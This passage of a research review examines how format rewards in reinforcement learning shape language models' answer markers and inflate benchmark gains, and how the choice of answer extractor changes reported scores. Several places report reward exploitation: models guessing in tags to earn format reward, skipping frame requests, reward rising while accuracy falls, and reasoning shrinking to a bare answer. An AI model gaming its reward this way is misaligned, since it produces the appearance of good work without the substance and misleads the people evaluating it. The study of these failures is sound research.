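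Content did improve with more training. Du and colleagues found that the run had levelled off because its learning rate was shrinking on a schedule. After they continued it for 2,000 steps at a constant rate, lenient accuracy was 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the untrained model in the same comparison. The share of answers in the right form had risen from 10.8% to 98.3%, so strict and lenient accuracy were equal.

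They also identified a separate group of features that the model needed for arithmetic. Removing these features from the trained model lowered lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a group of formatting features changed accuracy by less than a point. Yet adding the arithmetic features to the untrained model recovered only 6 points of a 34-point gain. Adding a constant set of features can make a model write in steps and mark its answer, but apparently it can't supply a calculation that has to change as the model writes.

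The trained model may still have been drawing on abilities it already had. The researchers took 29 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got right only after training, and found that the untrained version solved each at least once in 64 attempts. Formatting features also grew in 3B and 7B models, but attempts to show that those features affected these models' answers were inconclusive.

### When rewarding form lowers accuracy

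In the p-and-q model, a format-only reward doesn't affect content, but in real training it can make content worse. In one exploratory run, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was trained on 100 GSM8K problems with a reward only for putting the answer in tags. Use of the tags rose from 43.8% to 100%, while accuracy, measured by the last number in the response, fell from 22.8% to 2.5%. Most of the fall in accuracy happened in the first 20 steps.

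A likely reason is that a guess in tags earned the same reward as a careful solution in tags, so the reward did nothing to preserve the reasoning. This was a single run of a very small model, with 50 problems in each test, and most larger format-only runs improved. Still, it shows that a format reward can do harm even though it doesn't score content.

He, Qu and colleagues (2025) found a similar shortcut in *FrameThinker*, where they trained a 7B model to answer questions about long videos and let it request more frames before answering. When they added a format reward about as large as the accuracy reward, the model quickly stopped requesting frames. A malformed request would earn nothing, while an immediate answer, even a guess, safely earned the format reward.

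A format reward can make guessing more rewarding than looking at more frames, as in this invented example. Suppose guesses are correct 25% of the time and always follow the format. Looking at more frames raises accuracy to 60%, but 40% of those attempts contain a format error and score zero. With an accuracy reward alone, guessing earns 0.25 on average and looking earns 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Adding a format reward of 1 changes the averages to 1.25 and 0.96. In this example, guessing earns more whenever the format reward exceeds 0.275.

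He et al. removed the format reward. The software already ended an attempt after an invalid request, so the model still had to make valid requests to earn the accuracy reward.

Penalties can also do harm. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared a plain correctness reward with a stricter version that gave −1 to any response without a boxed answer. Under the strict version, Llama-3.1-8B wrote longer and longer responses without becoming more accurate, and its training eventually collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B followed the rule from early on, but later in training its accuracy fell and its reasoning became shorter.

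If a wrong answer in a box still earns 0, the −1 penalty multiplies the ratio of the push on form to the push on content by (1 + p) / p, compared with a simple gate, where p is the model's chance of being right. That factor is about 2.4 for a model that is right 70% of the time and 11 for one that is right 10% of the time. The penalty therefore pushes weak models toward form most strongly, which fits the collapse of Llama-3.1-8B. It doesn't explain the later decline of Qwen2.5-7B, which was already using the box. Long solutions may have run out of space before reaching the box more often, so the penalty may have discouraged long reasoning.

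### Adding a format reward or using a gate

Ways of combining format and correctness in a reward differ most in how they score a wrong answer in the right format and a right answer in the wrong format. The table assumes the checker can read answers in either format.

| Output | Format reward added | Gate | Gate with −1 penalty | Bonus only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, right form | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
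| Correct, wrong form | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Wrong, right form | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, wrong form | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

An added format reward, like the one for DeepSeek-R1's tags, gives the two middle rows (a correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format) the same total reward. The −1 penalty gives the wrong answer a higher reward, and a simple gate gives both answers zero. Of these schemes, only a format bonus reserved for correct answers gives the correct answer a higher reward.

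Suppose all eight outputs in a GRPO group are wrong, but two are correctly formatted. Under a gate, every reward is zero, so the group provides no learning signal. With an added format reward, the two correctly formatted outputs each get an advantage of +1.73, and the update reinforces their mistaken reasoning along with their format.

An added reward can still help a weak model get started. Suppose the chance of a correct answer, p, is 0.05 and the chance of the right form, q, is 0.1. Only about 4% of groups of eight outputs then contain one that passes the gate by being both correct and in the right form, while 57% contain at least one in the right form. Once the model has learned the form, about 34% of groups contain a correct, readable answer. By then nearly every output receives the added reward, so it has little effect on the update.

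The size of the format reward also matters. One run in the same exploratory study of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct weighted accuracy at 0.7 and format at 0.3. Use of the tags rose from 39.0% to 83.8%, and accuracy rose from 25.8% to 32.5%. Rewarding accuracy alone, with a lenient reader, led to a similar accuracy of 33.5%, but use of the requested tags fell to 6.2%. The effect of a format reward also depends on the scale of the other rewards. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) uses a format reward of 1 alongside a yes-or-no accuracy reward on checkable tasks and a score from −5 to 5 on open-ended ones, so the format reward can matter much less on open-ended tasks.

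Rewarding correct answers only when they are in the right format can be enough if the model often uses that format from the start. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer between answer tags and 0 otherwise, with no separate reward for format. The prompt made the model likely to use the tags even before training, and training quickly made it do so more reliably. According to the paper, complicated rewards also leave more room for exploitation. Verma describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and recommends giving the other parts of a reward only when the answer is correct.

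He and colleagues found that an unconditional bonus for requesting frames led their model to repeat the same request in a loop. Restricting the bonus to correct answers stopped the looping, but the model still made requests that contradicted its own reasoning, because irrelevant requests sometimes preceded correct answers and so earned the bonus.

A gate also doesn't ensure that the model keeps reasoning. In one long run by Du and colleagues, responses to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high. The model had learned to write only an answer in its tags. The same checkpoints still wrote solutions of normal length on GSM8K and MATH-500 problems outside the training set.

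## How much of a benchmark gain is a change of format?

A published benchmark result usually gives one score before training and one after, both from the same extractor. The difference can reflect both better answers and an extractor that finds answers more often. Rescoring the saved outputs with a second extractor can separate these two effects without new training.

### Scoring the same outputs twice

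Lyu did this for released models, using extractors copied from public code. The gain that one of these extractors finds is the reported gain. Lyu also wrote a fixed extractor that applies the same rules to both models and accepts a clearly stated answer in several places: in a box, alone on a line, or following a cue such as "the answer is" or "option". If it finds nothing, the answer counts as wrong for either model. The definitions are:

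reported gain = trained model's accuracy − base model's accuracy (public extractor)

fixed-extractor gain = the same difference (fixed extractor)

format gain = reported gain − fixed-extractor gain

format share = format gain / reported gain

The runner's question quoted earlier is one of 500 ARC-Challenge questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The gain is 30.6 points when measured with an extractor that reads only boxed answers, and 9.8 points when the fixed extractor is used on the same outputs. The format gain is therefore 20.8 points, or 68% of the first figure.

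Even 9.8 is probably too high. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's outputs but in only 7 of the trained model's. In 43 of those 56, the extractor from Qwen2.5-Math's evaluation code found the correct answer, usually because the model had written out the whole option on its own line. With that extractor the gain almost disappears:

| Extractor | Where it finds the answer | Gain in points |
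|---|---|---|
| Two box-only extractors | The last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | A box or a clear statement in the text | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math's extractor | A box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals extractor | A line of the form "Answer: X" | −1.8 |

If the true gain is 1.0, the format share in this example is about 97%.

### Four pairs of 7B models

Lyu tested seven pairs of base and trained models on ARC-Challenge, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version with up to ten options). Four pairs showed a clear gain measurable with the fixed extractor. All the trained models came from the SimpleRL releases, and three of those four pairs had Qwen base models.

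A comparison in this study is one pair of models on one benchmark, with one prompt and one public extractor. Lyu kept the 46 comparisons in which the reported gain was clearly positive and the fixed extractor found answers in at least half of each model's outputs, at similar rates for both. On average, the reported gain was 22.5 points and the fixed-extractor gain was 4.0. The pooled format share (total format gain divided by total reported gain) was 82%, with a 95% interval of 77% to 87%. Including every readable comparison with a non-zero reported gain, even a negative one, lowers the share to 75%.

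Among the outputs in which the fixed extractor found an answer, 26.6% of the base models' contained a box, compared with 58.3% of the trained models'. Most of the base models' other answers were in ordinary sentences. The difference was wider (34.7% and 81.9%) on questions where neither model reached the length limit, so it isn't explained by base models running out of space before writing a box.

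In mathematics, by contrast, both kinds of model already boxed 96% to 97% of the answers that the fixed extractor could read. Across eight comparisons on GSM8K and MATH-500, the average gain was 9.7 points with a box-only extractor and 9.6 with the fixed extractor. A model's gain can therefore be real on the subject it trained on and mostly illusory on other subjects.

Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so its rules could have produced the result. To check this, two language models read 2,720 of the responses and identified the option each one chose, and a third settled their disagreements. None of the three was shown the correct answer or told which model had written the response. When the fixed extractor found a letter, they agreed with it 98.6% of the time. When it found none, they often found one, and that letter was correct more often for the trained models (52%) than for the base models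 (39%). The fixed extractor had therefore slightly underestimated the real improvement. Based on the language models' readings, the format share is 77%, with an interval of 70% to 85%. The sample was too small to show whether this really differs from the fixed extractor's 82%, and no person has checked the responses.

### How far the 82% reaches

The two box-only extractors accounted for 89% of the reported gain used to calculate the pooled figure. For comparisons scored with Qwen2.5-Math's more tolerant extractor, the format share was 56%. That extractor also showed a clear gain much less often, in 9 of the 25 comparisons that the fixed extractor could read. A tolerant extractor thus reports fewer gains, and format accounts for less of each one.

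When different public extractors were applied to the same outputs, the highest and lowest gains differed by a median of 15 points across all of Lyu's combinations of pair, benchmark and prompt. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) applied five sets of extraction rules to five reasoning models and also found that the choice of rules significantly affected the scores.

The format share also depended on the prompt. It was 86% when the prompt did not ask for a format and 79% when it asked for a box, because base models then used the box more often. A pilot prompt replaced the model's default system message with a request for a box. With that prompt, the share was only 31% for one pair on MMLU, where the reported gain was 18.0 points and the gain measured with the fixed extractor was 12.4.

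Most of those 12.4 points came from the trained model giving an answer more often. The fixed extractor found no answer in 45% of the base model's outputs and 24% of the trained model's, but when it did find one, the two models were almost equally accurate (55.8% and 56.7%). Lyu's method doesn't count this improvement as a change of format. Answering more often is useful to users, but it is weak evidence that the model knows more.

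The result also did not hold for a larger model. For Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with DAPO, a different training recipe, the format share was 2.1% over nine comparisons, with an interval of −18.5% to 19.9%. Lyu had said in advance that a share below 40% on this pair would limit the main finding to models of 7B and below. When asked for a box, the 32B base model already used one in 99.2% of its outputs, so an extractor that reads only boxed answers missed very little.

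The 2.1% figure still calls for caution, because about 86% of the reported gain on this pair came from the prompt with no format instruction. Under that prompt, the trained model boxed only 15% of its answers and the base model about 1%. Gains measured from those few boxes with one box-only extractor were 9.8 to 12.2 points, while gains measured with the fixed extractor, which could read most of both models' outputs, were 10.4 to 12.8. The 32B model did improve by about ten points or more under this prompt, but the box-only extractor's agreement was largely a coincidence, since the two sets of gains came from different answers. With only one such pair, it is impossible to tell whether the model's size, its starting point or the DAPO recipe made the difference.

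The fixed extractor can also mislead. In a pilot with Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions, training lowered accuracy by 19 points when answers were scored with the fixed extractor, but made no difference with one box-only extractor and raised accuracy by 5 points with the other. After training, the model put more of its answers in places the fixed extractor doesn't read. Among the outputs that the fixed extractor could read, accuracy was about the same for the trained model (75.5%) and the base model (73.8%).

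### Could published results contain the same effect?

Lyu surveyed 18 recent releases of reasoning models and found 17 sets of multiple-choice results on subjects outside the models' training. For 13 of these, an extractor or other reader took the answer from generated text. One set was based on comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the options, which leaves no room for a format gain, and the method for the other three wasn't reported. A format gain could therefore arise in most of these results, but the survey doesn't measure one, and Lyu didn't choose the releases systematically.

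Nobody has yet split a published gain in this way. The nearest comparison is for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MMLU. Zeng and colleagues published scores for the same pair of models that Lyu tested, but they used a different prompt, random sampling and a different selection of questions.

| Measurement | Base model | Trained model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published by Zeng and colleagues | 38.0% | 56.6% | 18.6 |
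| Lyu's outputs, box-only extractor | 24.0% | 55.8% | 31.8 |
| Lyu's outputs, fixed extractor | 53.6% | 57.4% | 3.8 |

The trained model's score is nearly the same in all three rows, while the base model's varies by almost 30 points. A change of format would produce this pattern, but so could the other differences between the evaluations. Zeng and colleagues based their evaluation on Qwen2.5-Math's code, but that code's extractor gives a loss of 12.2 points on Lyu's outputs, so none of these readings reproduces the published gain.

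Another published figure looks much less inflated. *General-Reasoner* (Ma et al., 2025), which Lyu cites, reports a gain of 3.8 points on MMLU-Pro from Qwen2.5-7B to its trained successor. The gain was 2.4 points with Lyu's fixed extractor and the prompt that asks for a box, and 15.6 points with a box-only extractor. Readers therefore can't apply the 82% as a discount to published gains.

### Strict and lenient gains in new training runs

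Released models differ in many ways that an outside researcher can't control. Chang and colleagues ran their own training on GSM8K, with a reward that required the answer after `####`, and scored the same responses strictly and leniently. Strict accuracy equals lenient accuracy minus the answers that only the lenient reader can find, so:

strict gain = reduction in the gap between the two scores + lenient gain

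Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 11.07% under strict scoring and 70.74% under lenient scoring. After 100 training steps, it scored 75.36% under both. The strict score rose by 64.29 points and the lenient score by 4.62. The difference of 59.67 points, or 93% of the strict gain, came from closing the initial gap between the two scores.

| Model | Strict accuracy before | Strict accuracy after | Strict gain | Lenient gain |
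|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.1% | 75.4% | 64.3 | 4.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 10.2% | 41.5% | 31.3 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7% | 91.6% | 13.9 | −0.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.6% | 85.4% | 19.9 | 4.1 |

Under lenient scoring, the 95% intervals for the two smallest models' gains are about 2 to 7 points and 3 to 8 points, so some improvement probably remains after accounting for the change of format. These intervals cover variation from the choice of test questions but not between training runs. OLMo-2 gained 3.7 and 4.7 points in two further runs, so its gain is unlikely to be a fluke.

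Du and colleagues found a similar difference on a different test. Training on GSM8K raised strict accuracy on MATH-500 by 13 points and lenient accuracy by 3.

A better prompt recovered much of the strict gain without training. When Chang and colleagues reworded the request for `####`, the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B's strict score rose from 11.1% to 54.4%, and adding one solved example raised it to 55.5%. With these prompts, training added 20.1 and 16.8 points, respectively. The lenient gain persisted for Qwen2.5-1.5B, at 3.9 and 3.6 points, but SmolLM2's fell to 1.0 and 1.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Some of SmolLM2's apparent improvement in content may therefore have been due to the original prompt suiting it badly.

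On a new set of 500 arithmetic expressions, strict accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 1.0% to 98.8%. Lenient accuracy rose only from 98.4% to 98.8%, since the untrained model could already do nearly all of the arithmetic. For SmolLM2, lenient accuracy rose by 25.6 points with the reader that falls back on the last number, but by 10.0 points with Math-Verify, a public program that searches the whole response for mathematical answers.

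The choice of reader can reverse a conclusion about what a model can solve. Chang and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each GSM8K problem before and after training and counted the problems with at least one correct response. With the strict reader, the trained Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 49 problems that the untrained model had not, and failed 5 that the untrained model had solved. With Math-Verify, it gained 3 and lost 10, a difference small enough to be chance. A researcher with only the strict scores might conclude that training had enabled the model to solve dozens of new problems.

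### Changing the reward and the marker

Comparing strict and lenient gains can identify what changed, but not whether the reward for the marker caused the change. Chang and colleagues tested this by rewarding correct answers without requiring `####`. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the strict gain, averaged over three runs, fell from 62.68 to 7.33 points, a reduction of 88%. In SmolLM2, averaged over two runs, it fell from 31.15 points to a loss of 0.78 points.

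The three Qwen runs without the requirement ranged from a loss of 10.4 points to a gain of 21.9. Their reward didn't favor the marker, so its use may have drifted up in one run and down in another. In this experiment, most of the strict gain depended on rewarding the marker. These models didn't necessarily learn less mathematics, because strict scoring also misses any correct answers they gave in other forms.

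The researchers also asked for and rewarded a box instead of `####`. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 6.90 points with the box, compared with 69.07 with `####`. On the training reward's test, the model started at about 7% with `####` and 69% with a box, and finished at about 76% with either. Training with a different algorithm, Reinforce++, gave nearly the same contrast. For SmolLM2, the format made almost no difference, with gains of 29.64 points for `####` and 30.60 for a box, because an extractor could initially read few of its answers in either format.

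The choice of marker can therefore make the same training procedure look about ten times as effective on one model and make no difference on another. The gain depends mostly on how far the starting model's output is from the required format. Chang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on harder mathematics problems using a box as the answer marker, and the model already boxed 89% of its answers before training. Strict and lenient scores rose almost equally, by no more than 2.2 points in any of three runs.

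The content of answers can keep improving after their format has settled. When the researchers extended a `####` run from 100 to 300 steps, its gain under lenient scoring, measured separately, rose from 1.7 to 5.2 points, while its strict score hardly changed. This agrees with the long run by Du and colleagues described earlier. A study that stops after 100 steps may overstate the share of the gain that comes from format.

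### What human judges could establish

A lenient reader can credit a number that the model didn't present as its answer, so Chang and colleagues had people judge 625 responses. Two annotators first recorded the final answer, if any, in each response without seeing the correct answer. They then judged whether the recorded answer was correct, and a third person reviewed their disagreements. Some responses remained unclear, so each estimate is a range even before accounting for sampling error.

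| Model and test | Strict gain | Human-judged gain | 95% interval for human-judged gain | 95% interval for strict minus human-judged gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 64.3 | 2.1 to 4.8 | −27.2 to 30.4 | 33.9 to 91.5 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, GSM8K | 31.3 | 2.4 to 9.8 | −20.1 to 24.3 | 7.1 to 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 8.5 | −9.7 to −6.6 | −33.4 to 6.3 | 2.3 to 41.9 |

The intervals are wide because the annotators read only small samples of the responses. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, they read 105 of the 1,319 responses from before training and 61 of the 1,319 from after it. The intervals are also wider because the researchers used a cautious method that makes them all hold at once.

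The last column shows that in all three cases the strict gain was larger than the improvement in the answers that people recognized as the model's own. For Qwen2.5-1.5B the difference was at least 33.9 points, more than half of the strict gain.

Every interval for the human-judged gain includes zero, so the human judgments don't show whether the answers got better or worse. This holds even for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, where the central estimate is negative. The lenient reader's gains of 4.6 and 5.2 points on GSM8K fall inside the annotators' ranges, but that doesn't prove the lenient reader is accurate, because several other values would fit too. The annotators judged only the final answers, not the quality of the reasoning.

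### Were the starting models scored too low?

A reported gain can also be too large because the researchers measured the starting model badly. Chandak and colleagues argued this in 2025 about seven widely read papers on reinforcement learning. They compared the papers' scores for models before reinforcement learning with official or standardized scores, and found that most of the papers' scores were substantially lower. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than its starting model did when properly evaluated. They list answer formats, parsing, sampling temperature and limits on output length among the likely causes.

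*Spurious Rewards*, whose experiments with meaningless rewards were described earlier, was one of the seven. It reports a score of about 49% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training, but a standardized evaluation gives 64.3%. The difference of about 15 points is close to the gain the paper reported from rewarding the model only for boxing its answer, which was 16.4 points in the version that Chandak and colleagues examined and 13.8 in a later one. The format reward may therefore have done little more than recover points that the original evaluation missed.

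However, a better evaluation might also raise the trained model's score, and the gain would then remain. Checking this requires scoring both models the same way, which was impossible without the trained models or their outputs. Chandak and colleagues therefore asked researchers to release both.

The standardized figure comes from Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, who did score both models the same way for a set of released pairs. They used one software setup and a tolerant answer checker throughout, and averaged over several random seeds. For models already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions, most further reinforcement learning produced no significant improvement. For base models, the gains were large:

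| Starting model | MATH-500 before | After reinforcement learning | Developer's instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.3% | 76.9% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6% | 77.9% | 77.1% |

Both trained models in this table come from Zeng and colleagues' SimpleRL-Zoo release, which also supplied three of the four pairs behind the 82%. A gain of about 13 points with a tolerant checker is strong evidence that the position of the answer doesn't explain all of the improvement. This fits Lyu's finding that the format gain on mathematics was close to zero for models that already used boxes. Part of the gain may still come from finishing more responses, since untrained Qwen2.5-Math models often fall into repetition. In the last column, the developer's own instruction tuning matched or exceeded these gains, so they don't show that reinforcement learning was necessary.

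Format is only one source of error in these comparisons. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores on small competition sets varied with the random seed by a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. Changing only the hardware moved one model's score by up to 8 points. When they changed only the evaluation software instead, one model's score on AIME 2024 stayed at 26.6% and another's fell from 22.2% to 17.7%. They recommend checking whether expressions are equivalent instead of matching exact text, partly to avoid false gains from formatting. Rescoring with a second extractor can't correct for too few questions or seeds.

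### When a readable answer is worth having

A gain in format can be a real gain for someone whose software reads the output. If a program accepts only a number after `####`, it gets correct, usable answers to about 11 problems in 100 from the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B and about 75 from the trained model. The 64-point strict gain is the better measure of improvement for that program's owner, and the 4.6-point lenient gain is better for a person reading the same responses.

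The program's owner has cheaper options than training, though. Chang and colleagues raised the untrained model to about 55% by changing the prompt. The value of the trained habit also depends on the answer format the software requires. The simple-evals extractor needs a line beginning "Answer:", but Lyu's prompts contained no instruction to write one. That extractor gave the trained model a score of zero in 14 of the 25 comparisons outside mathematics that the fixed extractor could read.

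## Does a trained model still follow a request for a different convention?

Lyu never prompted the models for an "Answer:" line, so those zeros don't show whether the trained models would have written one if asked. Testing this requires a prompt that requests a different convention from the rewarded one, and a record of how well the model followed that prompt before training. Chang and colleagues had both in a crossed evaluation, in which models trained under one of two conventions were tested on requests for both.

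### Two training conventions and two requests

The researchers trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on the same 7,377 GSM8K questions. Every training prompt asked for the answer after `####` for one copy and in a box for the other, and the reward required the requested format. All other settings were the same. Each run lasted 100 updates, with 32 questions per update and eight outputs per question, and had no KL penalty. The researchers then tested both copies and the starting model on 1,319 questions, giving each question once with each format request.

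The starting model followed the `####` request in 95.45% of its responses and the box request in 99.77%, so poor adherence after training couldn't be a weakness the model already had.

A fixed program, the detector, checks whether a response follows the request. Depending on which format was requested, it looks for `####` followed by a number on the same line, or for a box with a complete pair of braces and something inside. It doesn't compare the answer with the answer key. One match anywhere is enough, even if the response also contains the other marker, which neither prompt forbids.

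Chang and colleagues summarize the results for each pair of trained models in one number, the interaction. If P(t, r) is the percentage of responses that follow request r from the model trained on convention t, then:

interaction = [P(####, ####) − P(box, ####)] − [P(####, box) − P(box, box)]

The interaction is zero if the two models differ by the same amount under both requests. For the pair with random seed 83 (the seed fixes the random choices made during training), it is:

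(99.70 − 60.12) − (99.62 − 99.85) ≈ 39.8 points

An interaction can be large even if training didn't make either model worse at following requests. Here, 35.3 of the 39.8 points come from the box-trained model following `####` requests less often than the starting model did, 4.3 from the `####`-trained model following them more often, and 0.2 from the box requests. A pair of SmolLM2-1.7B models had a larger interaction of 64.14 points, but their starting model had followed the `####` request only 28.73% of the time and the box request 17.21%. Much of that interaction could come from each model learning its own marker rather than forgetting the other. Training SmolLM2 with a reward that didn't require the marker gave an interaction of −6.52 points, so the interaction depended on rewarding the marker, at least in this one run.

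### Five pairs of runs

Chang and colleagues trained five pairs of 7B models and reported all five. They chose seeds 86 and 87 before extending the experiment. The table groups the box-trained models' responses to the `####` request by which markers they contained.

| Model | Only `####` | Both | Only a box | Neither | Follows the request | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,197 | 62 | 31 | 29 | 95.45% | |
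| Seed 83 | 75 | 718 | 523 | 3 | 60.12% | −35.33 |
| Seed 84 | 101 | 237 | 980 | 1 | 25.63% | −69.83 |
| Seed 85 | 1,244 | 48 | 26 | 1 | 97.95% | +2.50 |
| Seed 86 | 367 | 418 | 530 | 4 | 59.51% | −35.94 |
| Seed 87 | 48 | 230 | 1,038 | 3 | 21.08% | −74.37 |

The four models that got worse left out the requested marker 3,082 times in total. In 3,071 of those responses, they still marked the answer, but with the box that training had rewarded.

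Adherence also understates how often the trained model used the box, because the detector counts a response with both markers as following the request. A program that reads the number after `####` can still use such a response. With seed 83, more than half of the responses contained both markers. Including those with only a box, 94% of responses contained a box that the prompt hadn't requested, up from 7% before training.

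The average change was −42.59 points, but it is a poor guide to another run. Although seed 85 used the same recipe as the others, its model followed the `####` request slightly more often than before training. Chang and colleagues do not explain this exception.

On GSM8K, box training mostly harmed the placement of answers. Strict scoring, which looks for the answer after `####`, counted 1,025 correct answers from the starting model but only 744 from the box-trained model with seed 83. Across the five pairs, the interaction averaged 42.70 points under strict scoring and −0.20 points with Math-Verify, which searches the whole response.

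### Why did the box spread and not the hash signs?

Training on `####` did no comparable damage. When the prompt asked for a box, each of the five models trained on `####` gave one in at least 99.55% of its responses. None of the 6,595 responses contained a number after `####`.

Chang and colleagues favor the interpretation that the effect of rewarding a marker depends on how familiar the model already is with it. The box was probably Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's habitual marker before the experiment. The untrained model put a box in 93 of its 1,319 responses to the `####` request, but never wrote a number after `####` when the prompt asked for a box. On the harder problems of MATH-500, it followed the `####` request only 63.4% of the time and the box request 99.0%. Rewarding the box may therefore have strengthened a habit that already competed with the `####` request, whereas the model had no comparable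 habit of using `####`.

The amount of direct pressure on formatting doesn't explain the asymmetry, because the box was the marker that spread even though the `####` reward had more formatting to correct. In the starting model's responses, the `####` reward program accepted 195 fewer answers than Math-Verify did, while the box program accepted only 48 fewer.

The box reward should have put very little pressure on the model to use boxes, because it already used one in nearly every response to a box request. Training sampled outputs more randomly than testing did, so boxes may have been somewhat less common during training. Even so, the habit seems to have spread to the `####` prompt mainly as a side effect of updates made under the box prompt. The reward never depended on how the model responded to a `####` request, and there was no KL penalty to limit changes in that behavior. This might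 also be why the seeds differed so much.

The position of the markers could matter as well. A box fits into the last sentence of a solution, while `####` usually goes on a line after it. If a model trained to box its answers is asked for `####`, it may write "so there are `\boxed{18}` rolls" and stop before adding the `####` line. A model trained on `####` doesn't have this problem when the prompt asks for a box, because the box comes first.

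Separating these explanations would require controlling how familiar each marker is. Zhao and colleagues have shown how to control what a model reads before reinforcement learning. Researchers could pretrain one model on solutions that mostly use boxes and another on the same solutions with mostly `####`, then run the crossed evaluation on both. The asymmetry should reverse if familiarity is the cause, whereas the box should spread in both models if position is the cause. A version that needs less compute would teach an existing model two invented markers equally often, one inside the closing sentence and one after it. Frequency alone is not a reliable measure of familiarity, since Zhao and colleagues found that the most common format before training was not always the one that took over.

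### Two other ways of asking

This drop could depend on the exact wording of the request, so Chang and colleagues reworded it twice and tested all the models on 300 of the questions. The original request was to "output the final answer after '####'". The new versions replaced "output" with "give" and "present", and also rephrased the instruction to work step by step. The table shows how often the box-trained models followed each version.

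| Model | "Output" | "Give" | "Present" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 96.0% | 86.7% | 84.3% |
| Seed 83 | 63.3% | 42.0% | 31.7% |
| Seed 84 | 24.7% | 45.7% | 27.3% |
| Seed 85 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 94.7% |
| Seed 86 | 61.3% | 49.0% | 41.7% |
| Seed 87 | 25.0% | 27.7% | 21.0% |

The same four models got worse and seed 85 improved under every wording. Within a run, though, a trivial change in wording could greatly affect adherence. Changing "output" to "present" halved it for seed 83, and changing "output" to "give" nearly doubled it for seed 84. A single prompt is therefore enough to establish that a model has a problem, but not to measure its size precisely.

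All three versions are polite, mean nearly the same thing, and appear in the same position. None of them forbids the box, mentions that a program will read the answer, or moves the request into the system message. A user who noticed the unwanted boxes would probably try one of these changes next.

### Changing only the marker in worked examples

Because reinforcement learning changes many things about a model's responses at once, Chang and colleagues isolated the effect of the marker with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate supplied answers. They made two copies of 7,377 worked GSM8K solutions, identical except for the final marker, and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on each copy. The training prompts contained only the question. They then tested the models on 500 other questions with both requests, sampling four responses to each.

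| Marker in the examples | Marker requested | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| `####` | `####` | 53.8% | 53.9% |
| `####` | box | 0.0% | 56.2% |
| box | `####` | 0.1% | 56.2% |
| box | box | 55.6% | 55.6% |

Both models gave about as many correct answers whichever format the prompt requested, but they almost never put those answers in the requested format unless the examples had used it too. Two more runs of each kind gave nearly identical results. The starting model's strict accuracy was 55.9 points higher with boxes than with `####`, so the box examples mostly preserved an existing preference, while the `####` examples reversed it.

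This experiment shows that a model can learn a marker as a habit separate from the rest of the solution, and that even the familiar box is not immune to this kind of training. It doesn't show that imitation is always worse than reinforcement learning for following requests. The model was smaller than in the crossed evaluation, the learning rate was ten times as high, and no training prompt mentioned a format, so the examples taught the model to use the marker regardless of the prompt. Training also lowered lenient accuracy, which had started at 69.95%.

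Older experiments found the same rigidity with entire types of answer. In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022), a model trained for 300 steps on a true-or-false task responded with "True" or "False" 90% of the time when given a trivia question and a solved example. *InstructReplay* (2026) reports a broader loss after fine-tuning three models on short factual answers. Their compliance fell by 11 points for instructions about length and by 55 points or more for instructions about structure or specific content.

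### A parallel from medicine

*Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues, 2025) is the closest independent parallel to the crossed evaluation. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by either imitation or reinforcement learning, to answer medical questions as multiple choice, short text or a ranked list. They then tested the resulting models on all three formats. The table gives the models' average accuracy, and a language model judged the short answers and lists.

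| Training | Multiple choice | Short answer | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Imitation, multiple choice | 39.6% | 48.0% | 57.7% |
| Imitation, short answers | 37.7% | 46.6% | 51.2% |
| Imitation, lists | 10.7% | 1.2% | 48.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, multiple choice | 39.3% | 46.3% | 40.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, short answers | 36.8% | 25.2% | 3.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, lists | 22.4% | 19.0% | 56.6% |

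The model trained to imitate lists kept writing lists when the prompt asked for another format, which made its short answers almost useless. Taveekitworachai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is more robust than imitation to a change of format. Their results support this only for training on lists, and even there reinforcement learning cut short-answer accuracy by more than half. When models were trained on multiple-choice answers, imitation did at least as well as reinforcement learning on all three formats. When they were trained on short answers, reinforcement learning nearly eliminated correct lists, while imitation raised accuracy on them.

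The model failed on lists because the reward for short answers accepted any text that contained the correct answer. It learned to put several answers in one box and carried this habit into its lists. The reward also mattered in another list-trained model, where a language model acted as judge. Replacing that judge raised accuracy on short answers from 30.4% to 43.2%, the level before any training.

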